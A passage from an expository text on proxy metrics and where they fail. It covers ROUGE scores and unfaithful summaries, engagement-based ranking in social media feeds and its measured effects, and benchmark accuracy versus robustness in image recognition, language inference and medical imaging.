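The ROUGE-L row shows the earlier failure again on a stronger network, with nearly twice the fall in readability. All the RL runs in this study included a maximum-likelihood term, so adding one doesn't guarantee readable text. ROUGE-2 also fell in the same run, from 17.78 to 16.30, which was a sign of trouble that could be seen without human raters.

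The combined rewards made summaries more relevant, and the fitted weights, which favour question answering, did so with no significant loss of readability. But the fitted metric also misses some differences in readability. It gives both combined systems a score of about 136.4, although their readability ratings differ by a full point.

### Summaries that match the reference but not the facts

Raters who judge readability and relevance may not notice when a summary is false. The mixed-loss summary of the Button article contains no string of fragments, but it makes the nonsensical claim that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

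Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how often generated summaries contain material the source article doesn't support. Three trained annotators compared summaries from four neural networks with the original articles in XSum, a data set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Between 73% and 79% of each network's summaries contained unsupported material. Most of it was new information rather than a distortion of the article, and over 90% of these additions were wrong.

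One network's summary incorrectly described Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, as "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and as the winner of the mayoral election. The summary's ROUGE-1 score was 45.7, far above the network's average of 30.

No one had trained these networks on ROUGE. A more likely cause is the reference summaries, 76.9% of which also contained unsupported material. XSum used the opening sentence of each article as its summary and removed it from the text, so the remaining text didn't support any name or date that appeared only in that sentence. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but a network that imitates them learns to add details it can't derive from the article. ROUGE rewards the details that happen to match the reference, and *FactPEGASUS* (2022) points out that a more factual system can lose points by leaving them out.

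XSum is an extreme case. In a smaller human evaluation, *FEQA* (2020) found that networks trained on CNN/Daily Mail mostly copied from the article and were significantly more faithful to it than networks trained on XSum.

The network with the highest ROUGE scores also produced the most faithful summaries, probably because it was first trained on a large body of other text. But for individual summaries, ROUGE's correlation with faithfulness was below 0.2, compared with 0.43 for a classifier that estimates whether the article implies the summary. When Maynez and colleagues used this classifier to choose among the four networks' summaries, the share of faithful ones rose from 26.9% for the best single network to 31.5%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.42 to 35.93.

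### When people preferred the low scores

Until about 2022, the systems with the best ROUGE scores had all learned from the same references that the metric used. Large language models could summarize an article from a plain instruction, without training on those references. Goyal and colleagues compared a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with another model, T0, and with BRIO, the leading system trained on the standard data sets. They collected 200 new articles from CNN and the BBC and asked people which summaries they would like to see while browsing the web.

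By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was the best, or tied for best, for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles, compared with 36% and 20% for BRIO. But on the older test sets with reference summaries, GPT-3's ROUGE-L score was about 7 points below BRIO's for CNN and 20 points below for the BBC. Researchers had generally trusted ROUGE when the gap between two systems was 5 points or more. GPT-3 also scored below lead-3 on ROUGE.

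GPT-3 wrote longer summaries than BRIO, which may have led some judges to prefer them. Three people judged each article, and all three chose GPT-3's summary for fewer than 30% of the articles. Even so, ROUGE ranked the systems in the opposite order from the human judges. T0 scored higher than GPT-3 on the three data sets whose references it had trained on and lower on the fourth, which suggests that ROUGE partly measured how well a system had learned the style of each data set's references.

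Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, found that the reference summaries were often poor. Raters gave XSum's references an average faithfulness score of 0.37, where 1 means every summary is faithful, compared with 0.97 for an instruction-tuned GPT-3. Putting five references into the prompt as examples lowered the model's score to 0.77.

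Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better references would make ROUGE a better measure of faithfulness. With the original XSum references, systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be slightly less faithful, with a rank correlation of −0.27. The correlation became clearly positive when freelance writers supplied new reference summaries for some of the articles. Much of the trouble on XSum therefore came from the references rather than from counting matches. Better references would probably not have prevented the fragments that RL produced, because a stray "the" would match a good reference too.

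In a blind comparison at equal length, raters preferred the freelancers' summaries and the model's equally often overall. The raters disagreed so much that the result seemed to depend on taste. Once summaries are this good, a single human reference is a poor standard for a metric, and even human ratings need large samples to show a difference.

### Checking summaries against the article

More recent work compares the summary with the article instead of a reference. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) argues for this approach because a system can have a good ROUGE score and still be unfaithful. It also criticizes FactCC, an earlier automatic checker, because its yes-or-no verdicts don't distinguish a mild paraphrase from a complete fabrication.

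Language models can now act as the checkers, and developers test how well they do it. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a language model, includes two tests in which the model reads an article and a summary and answers whether the article supports the summary. One has 400 items based on CNN/Daily Mail. The other has 1,250 items based on XSum and comes from the study by Maynez and colleagues, so it tests the model on errors that ROUGE missed in 2020.

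These checks are proxy metrics too. Goyal and colleagues tried seven automatic metrics that need no reference, and none of them reliably ranked the systems as people did. Several gave GPT-3 low scores for factual accuracy, although the researchers rarely found errors in its summaries. Some of these metrics had been trained with the old references as examples of correct summaries. A system can also easily pass a check against the article by copying the article's first sentence. Maynez and colleagues therefore advised using such a check together with a reference-based metric like ROUGE.

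## Clicks, watch time and engagement in recommendation feeds

Researchers in translation and summarization at least had references written by people. Recommendation feeds have no such reference, because nobody can write down in advance which posts a particular user ought to see. Platforms instead record engagement, which includes clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent, and they can collect it from every user without asking any questions.

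### How a feed ranks posts

Details differ between companies, but the usual procedure has four steps:

1. The program gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and often some from other accounts.
2. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts the probability that this user will take each of several actions.
3. The program multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds the results.
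4. It sorts the posts by this total and shows the highest first.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

The weights matter a great deal. In an example with invented numbers, a like has a weight of 1, a reshare has a weight of 5, and the company is deciding how much weight to give a comment.

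| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a reshare | Score if a comment counts 2 | Score if a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| An angry post about politics | 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.23 | 0.35 |

The photo ranks first until the weight on comments passes about 3.3. Above that, the political post ranks first, although the user's tastes and the predictions haven't changed. The score also doesn't reflect why somebody comments. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, observe that a user might reply to a post out of anger, click on it only to find out what it is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. They add that it is hard to tell whether any set of weights matches what the designers meant by value.

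This kind of ranking resembles best-of-n selection, with other people's posts as the n outputs. A user who scrolls through 30 posts sees only the top of a much larger pool. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) estimated in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* that Twitter's algorithm cut the visibility of tweets with no likes by about 88%.

A feed, unlike best-of-n, also changes the pool it selects from, because people who post want attention and learn to produce whatever ranks highly. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes this as a feedback loop whose outcome the engineers only partly control.

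### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

The simplest proxy metric for a video's value is whether people click on it. But people click before seeing the video, so a misleading title or thumbnail works as well as a good video. In 2012, YouTube began to favour videos that people went on to watch, and watch time replaced clicks as the main metric it optimized.

Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin at Google described a later version of the system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). They trained a model to tell clicked videos from unclicked ones, weighting each click by the time the user then spent watching and each unclicked video by 1. If YouTube shows a video N times and k people click, the odds that the model learns are the total watch time divided by N − k. Because most people don't click, this is close to the average watch time per showing.

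Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. The first has a deceptive thumbnail, so 100 people click, but they leave after half a minute on average. The second gets 40 clicks, and those people stay for five minutes. Ranking by click rate puts the deceptive video first, 10% to 4%. The weighted method puts it second, because the odds are the total minutes watched divided by the number of showings without a click. That gives 50/900, or 0.06, for the deceptive video and 200/960, or 0.21, for the other.

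Watch time was a better metric than clicks because a deceptive thumbnail was no longer enough for a video to score well. But it left other errors in place. A long video can accumulate more watch time than a short one that answers the same question faster, and watch time doesn't distinguish videos people loved from videos they regretted watching. The engineers judged their system by engagement measures such as clicks and watch time, which can't reveal that kind of error.

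A signal's meaning can also change after a company chooses it. Milli, Belli and Hardt give the example of Twitter's videos, which began to play automatically. After that, a "view" was presumably weaker evidence that the user had wanted to watch.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's early algorithm optimized for clicks, likes, comments and total time spent on the site. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations among friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

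Facebook still needed a way to measure its new stated goal, better relationships. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, it gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were. Arguments could score highly under this system because they generate many comments.

Facebook's own researchers warned that misinformation and hostile material were unusually common among reshared posts. Some political parties in Europe had told the company that they were publishing more attacks on opponents because attacks now spread further. Facebook replied that partisan division had been growing for decades before the platform existed, and that a change in ranking had not caused it. That is a reasonable response to the charge that Facebook divided society, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint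 that the score rewarded posts for provoking people.

Facebook later changed some of the weights, and in 2020 it cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. The *Washington Post*, also drawing on internal documents, reported that users then saw less misinformation and were no less active. These accounts come from a selection of leaked documents, and outsiders can't rerun the analyses. They are good evidence of what Facebook's staff believed, but weaker evidence of how large the effects were.

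### Do choices reveal what people want?

The argument for measuring value by engagement comes from the economic idea that people's choices reveal their preferences. Choosing means giving something up, while answering a survey does not. Someone who claims to want documentaries but watches car chases every night may prefer car chases. On this view, a feed that holds people's attention for longer serves them better, and critics are substituting their own tastes for those of the users.

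The opposing view is that people's preferences are often inconsistent. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking ("system 1") from slow, reflective thinking ("system 2"), and a person can want different things from the same feed depending on which they are using. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan built a mathematical model of such users in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2024). In their model, people can keep scrolling on impulse when, on reflection, they would rather stop.

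A simplified version shows why this matters for measurement. Suppose that after each post, the user impulsively continues to the next one with probability p. The user then sees 1/(1 − p) posts on average. Each post takes a minute, and a minute spent on something else is worth 1 unit to the user.

| Feed | Value of each post | p | Average minutes | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.90 | 10 | +5 |
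| B | 0.8 | 0.95 | 20 | −4 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.95 | 20 | +10 |

A company that compared feeds A and B by time spent would choose B, even though B leaves users worse off than if they had never opened the app. Users spend just as long on feed C, which is the best of the three. Since time spent is the same for B and C, more of it is evidence of neither harm nor value, and someone has to measure value separately.

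Recommenders could use data on when people come back, since a considered decision to return may be better evidence of what they value than the minutes they then spend. Milli, Carroll and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Arpit Agarwal and others that builds a recommender on this idea. But people also return out of habit, so return visits are also a proxy, though probably a better one than minutes.

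### An audit of Twitter's feed

If engagement ranking exploits impulse, users should like its selections less when asked to think about them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023. They registered their hypotheses and analysis methods in advance, so they couldn't pick the best-looking results afterwards.

The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 people. Participants could take part in up to four rounds, and the final data contained 1,730 sets of responses. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each participant, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. They used this chronological feed as the baseline because it depends on whom people choose to follow,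 not on predicted engagement.

Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, how the tweet made them feel, and whether it was political. If it was political, they also answered questions about its leaning, its hostility toward the other side, and its effect on their view of people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

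In the table, anger runs from 0 to 4, and wanting similar tweets runs from −1 (no) to 1 (yes). The last column gives the effect in standard deviations of the ratings in the chronological feed.

| Measure | Chronological feed | Engagement feed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Share of tweets hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
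| Wants similar tweets, all tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wants similar tweets, political tweets | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

Among political tweets alone, the author's anger was 0.75 standard deviations higher in the engagement feed. Its tweets also made readers feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side. All of these differences remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested.

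The researchers had expected the engagement feed to make people happier and less angry, since Twitter tunes its algorithm to keep users coming back. Readers reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

In Twitter's own randomized tests, its algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. But in the audit, users wanted the algorithm's selections only slightly more than the newest tweets from people they followed, and they wanted its political selections less. This is hard to explain if engagement simply reflects what people want.

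The gap is easy to exaggerate, though. Even for political tweets from the engagement feed, the average answer was well above zero, so "yes" was more common than "no". Participants may also have denied wanting angry tweets because admitting it sounds bad. They also rated every tweet, when normally they would have scrolled past many. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

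Milli, Carroll and colleagues then simulated a feed based on the users' own answers. They took the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated and kept the ten that participant most wanted, breaking ties at random. This selection was less partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, and it contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness.

But the selection was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. The selection also didn't significantly improve readers' opinions of the two sides compared with the engagement feed. The change would probably please readers who found the engagement feed unpleasant, but it might not satisfy people worried about political isolation.

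When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the simulated feed contained much less hostility and favoured the reader's own side less heavily. That version relies on a judgment about what is good for public debate as well as on the user's wishes. Both versions chose from only about 20 tweets, half of them already selected for engagement, so a real platform with a larger pool might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

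### Experiments that changed the feed

The audit measured reactions to single tweets, not whether a feed changes people over weeks or months. The largest early experiments on that question found little sign that it does.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and hostility toward the other party did not change detectably. The chronological feed had mixed effects on what they saw. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.

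A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. This also reduced their exposure to uncivil content and posts from repeated sources of misinformation, but had no measurable effect on polarization. On YouTube, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reached a similar conclusion from three experiments with more one-sided recommendations about gun policy and the minimum wage. Other studies of YouTube found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and outside links, which suggests that viewer demand plays a role as well as the algorithm.

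Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, complicate these null results. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Because 24% had used the chronological feed beforehand, the experiment could test the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

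Among people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations, and views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, these people became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities. Among people who switched the algorithm off, neither engagement nor views changed significantly.

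The asymmetry may explain the earlier results on Meta's platforms. X's algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organizations. People who switched to it began following conservative activists, and those accounts stay in a user's feed after the algorithm is switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off would therefore miss its lasting effects. Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out another possibility, that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed respond differently from everyone else.

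Switching the algorithm on raised engagement without any detectable change in subjective wellbeing. This result is more relevant to the gap between engagement and value than the political shift, which is not in itself evidence that a feed serves its users badly. But subjective wellbeing is a very broad measure, and a better feed might improve someone's half-hour on X without changing how satisfied they are with life.

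Neither switch significantly affected how warmly people felt toward the two parties. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) did find such an effect from changing the feed's content more directly. A browser extension reordered volunteers' X feeds during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that showed at least four. These posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

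Participants used their feeds normally for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. The study was completed by 1,256 people, who rated the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts rated it 2.11 degrees warmer than a control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. In surveys within the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the first group and rose by about 5 in the second. The emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

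The shifts in warmth are small, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each equals about three years of the long-term change in American attitudes. The experiment cut exposure by 91%, which may be why a week was enough to produce an effect that other experiments didn't find.

The study also gives some evidence about how much engagement a platform would lose by ranking posts differently. Participants who saw fewer flagged posts didn't use X significantly less, and Piccardi and colleagues concluded that any loss of engagement would be small. The data don't fully support that conclusion. The reshare rate was 0.46% in this group and 0.74% in its control group. The study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance, but a company that measures its success in reshares might not consider a loss of more than a third small.

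### Other signals of value

As an alternative to measuring engagement, platforms ask users directly, through surveys and buttons for unwanted posts. But most users rarely respond, and nobody would answer a question about every item. A company can train a model to predict the missing answers, much as developers train chatbots on user ratings, but the feed then optimizes the model's predictions, so the model's errors affect what users see.

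Milli, Belli and Hardt tried to use a small amount of explicit feedback to infer whether users valued the notifications that Twitter sends to recommend tweets. They used three days of data from millions of users. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and assumed that anyone who clicked "See less often" did not value the notification. Their model then estimated how strongly each other action indicated value, based on how it occurred together with that click. They set the prior probability that a user valued a notification at 0.5.

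| Action | First version of the model | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Following a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |

In the first version of the model, clicking on a notification appeared to be evidence against valuing it, because people often open a notification to see what it is before deciding they want fewer like it. Once the model accounted for this, its estimates became plausible. The model also treated a long time in the app as stronger evidence that the user valued the notification if it had brought them there than if they were already browsing.

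The method replaces hand-picked weights with assumptions that are easier to discuss but could still be wrong. Choosing "likes" as the trusted signal would have been risky, for example, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. The evaluation checked only whether the estimates made sense. Milli, Belli and Hardt point out that engagement figures can't validate a measure that is meant to differ from engagement. They suggest comparing the measure with users' survey answers and watching whether more people complain or leave after the company adopts it.

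Surveys have problems too, because the answers depend on how researchers ask the question. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 American social media users aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news and science posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but had not engaged with reliable sources more than with unreliable ones. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then seeing many more.

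In interviews, the participants arranged posts for a fictional user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources at the top. The study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately left out four people who didn't have one. The engagement ranking was also the same for everyone, so it was much cruder than a real feed.

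The young adults' feeds mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement ranking did, whereas in the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preference removed posts from the other side. The samples, the posts and the question all differed. Twitter users judged one tweet at a time for themselves, while the young adults first discussed what a good feed should contain and then built one for somebody else. People may well recommend more balanced news to others than they would choose to read themselves.

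## Benchmark accuracy without robustness

In image recognition, a program's accuracy on a benchmark is the share of pictures for which its answer matches the label people gave. This is a proxy metric, because people want a program that also works on their own photographs. It looks much closer to the intended quality than clicks or matching words do, because there is usually an agreed answer to whether a photograph shows a cat, but none to whether a post belongs in somebody's feed.

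### What held-out accuracy guarantees

Developers usually split their labelled examples at random, train a model on one part and test it on the rest. A model that has only memorized its training examples will do badly on the test examples. With 10,000 test pictures, the measured accuracy is usually within about one percentage point of what the model would achieve on an unlimited supply of similar pictures.

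This guarantee holds only if the new pictures come from the same source and are selected in the same way, and if nobody used the test results to choose the model. It covers only average accuracy, so a model can score 95% while failing on every picture of a kind that makes up 5% of the test.

The best-known benchmark of this type is ImageNet, a collection of internet photographs in 1,000 categories, 50,000 of which researchers use for testing. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular in 2012, classified 56.5% of the test pictures correctly with its top prediction. By 2018, the best networks classified about 83% correctly. Researchers had compared one design after another on the same pictures, which violates the second condition.

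### Shortcut learning

A model that does well on held-out test examples may still have learned the wrong thing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on held-out examples from the same source as the training data but fails on examples that differ systematically from them.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape, because it had learned to classify by position. A network that recognized the shapes, or one that counted white pixels, would have done just as well on the first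 test, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

Real photographs contain similar regularities. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass but may fail to recognize a cow on a beach. A random train-test split doesn't reveal the problem because the held-out cows are mostly on grass too.

### A second ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the procedure that had produced the original. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from about the same years. Online workers picked out the photographs that showed each category, and the researchers used 10,000 of these for the new test.

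Accuracy fell by roughly 10 to 14 percentage points on the new test, but the ranking of the networks hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. These results count against the obvious explanation for the drop, years of tuning to the old images, because the later networks had benefited from the most tuning and should therefore have lost the most accuracy.

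A more likely cause is that the new pictures were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each network has a skill, each picture has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. If pictures become harder on average but their difficulty varies as much as before, then

new accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d reflects the increase in difficulty. Setting d to 0.33 for every system comes close to the measured results.

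| System | Old test | New test | Predicted with d = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 67.4% |
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43.4% |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.8% |

The best networks lost slightly fewer points than AlexNet, but that doesn't make them more robust. In this model, the same increase in difficulty lowers a network's accuracy by fewer points the further that accuracy is from 50%.

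Small changes in how the pictures were selected had large effects. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when the researchers took only the pictures that workers had chosen most often, and 11.8 points lower when they matched the rates at which workers chose the original pictures. Both sets had correct labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2020 that noise in these rates explained most of the drop. With only about ten workers judging each picture, some pictures reached the required rate by luck. This regressional effect made the new test harder than its designers intended.

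Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy by the same amount. But their results are good evidence that competition on a single test set produced real gains on similar photographs.

### Damaged pictures and unusual angles

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies common kinds of damage, such as pixelation, blur and simulated snow, to ImageNet's test pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet with ResNet, a newer and much more accurate family of networks. They found that the ResNet networks recognized more of the damaged pictures, but that damage lowered their accuracy by about as much as it lowered AlexNet's.

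For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph household objects in their homes. Instructions on each person's phone specified a randomly chosen room, camera angle and object orientation. A chair might therefore lie on its side in a bathroom, which is rare in photographs people share online. ObjectNet has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, of which 113 also occur in ImageNet. On those 113, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 showed a 40–45% drop in performance compared with ImageNet. Newer networks did better on both tests, but the gap remained large.

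Some of ObjectNet's pictures are hard for people too, and few users need a program to recognize an upside-down teapot. But the pictures are easier than ImageNet's in other ways, because the objects are mostly centered and unobstructed. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore probably comes from the unusual angles and settings.

### Language tests that need only half the question

In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Researchers hoped this would test whether programs understood sentences. To build two large data sets, SNLI and MultiNLI, they showed online workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

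In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, compared with about 34% and 35% for always giving the most common answer.

It could do this because the workers had habits. Many contradicted a premise by using words such as "not" or "nobody". They often added a purpose when they needed a statement that was possible but not certain, and replaced a specific word such as "dog" with "animal" when they needed one that followed from the premise.

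Gururangan and colleagues then separated the test examples that this classifier got right from those it got wrong. DIIN, one of the best systems that read both sentences, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The second figure is well above chance, so the system had learned something about how two sentences relate, but less than its overall score of 86.5% suggested.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a different shortcut, the assumption that a premise implies any hypothesis made from its words. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples fit this rule and only 261 contradict it. The researchers generated some sentence pairs for which the rule gives the right answer and others for which it gives the wrong one, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

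BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on MultiNLI and at least 95% on the new pairs that fit the rule. On pairs that broke it, BERT scored 16% when the hypothesis rearranged the premise's words and 4% when it copied an unbroken stretch of them. Random guessing would have scored 50%, but BERT labeled nearly every pair as one where the premise implied the hypothesis. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of all the pairs. Online workers averaged only 76%, so the sentences were harder than usual, but the workers made about as many errors on pairs that fit the rule as on pairs that broke it.

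Adding 30,000 similar pairs to BERT's training data raised its score on the new test to about 100%, but its MultiNLI score only rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. MultiNLI accuracy therefore couldn't distinguish a model that used the shortcut from one that didn't. But when the researchers left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT did well on several of the omitted types and still got every misleading passive sentence wrong.

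Researchers later tried to build benchmarks without these clues. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote examples that existing models got wrong. On the second of its three rounds, a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 43.3% when it read both the premise and the hypothesis, while a version trained only on hypotheses scored 42.6%. On the ordinary examples in SNLI, the same two versions scored 83.5% and 47.0%. Reading the premise therefore added 36.5 points on SNLI but only 0.7 on the adversarial examples.

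### Reading the hospital instead of the disease

Shortcuts matter more when a benchmark is meant to show that a program is ready for patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test whether neural networks worked at hospitals that hadn't supplied their training data. As Geirhos and colleagues recount, a network that had detected pneumonia successfully did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token in the image, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

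An example with invented numbers shows how well this can work. Hospital A contributes 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them from patients with pneumonia. Hospital B contributes another 1,000, only 10 of them from patients with pneumonia. A program given only the hospital's name gives every patient from A a higher risk score than every patient from B.

Medical researchers often measure such programs by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. This program's AUC is about 0.78 on the two hospitals' pooled data, although it can't tell sick patients from healthy ones within either.

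Programs that detect COVID-19 had similar problems. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent systems relied on features unrelated to the disease and failed in new hospitals. The way developers had collected the training data made such shortcuts easy to learn. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for this.

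Careful data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used programs that each looked for one irrelevant feature. Sharpness and contrast helped separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early public data set from computer scientists, but not in three data sets that medical professionals curated.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a program at another hospital isn't enough to catch a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there too. If most hospitals X-ray their sickest patients lying down, a program that detects a patient's position could pass the test at all of them.

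A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a program used a shortcut. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a COVID-19 network on a second set of patients from the same institution, and its AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The second set extended almost a year further into the pandemic, so changes in the patients or the virus may have contributed.

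### One training procedure, many models

In the pneumonia case, knowing the hospital improved predictions on the training data, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse on the held-out test. Even when robustness would not lower the test score, training can leave a model's behaviour undetermined. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same held-out accuracy. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

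A machine learning pipeline can be underspecified even when its goal is clear. Doctors may agree exactly on what counts as a disease while many different rules for detecting it still fit the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early data determine only this rate, which is 0.3 per day both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10.

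Both settings fit the early case counts equally well, but their forecasts differ. In this model, the largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R is β times D. This peak is about 23% with the first setting and 40% with the second. More precise counts from the first week or two wouldn't help much in choosing between them.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines things like the starting values of those numbers and the order of the training pictures. The researchers then tested all 50 on ObjectNet and on the most severely damaged images in ImageNet-C.

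| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

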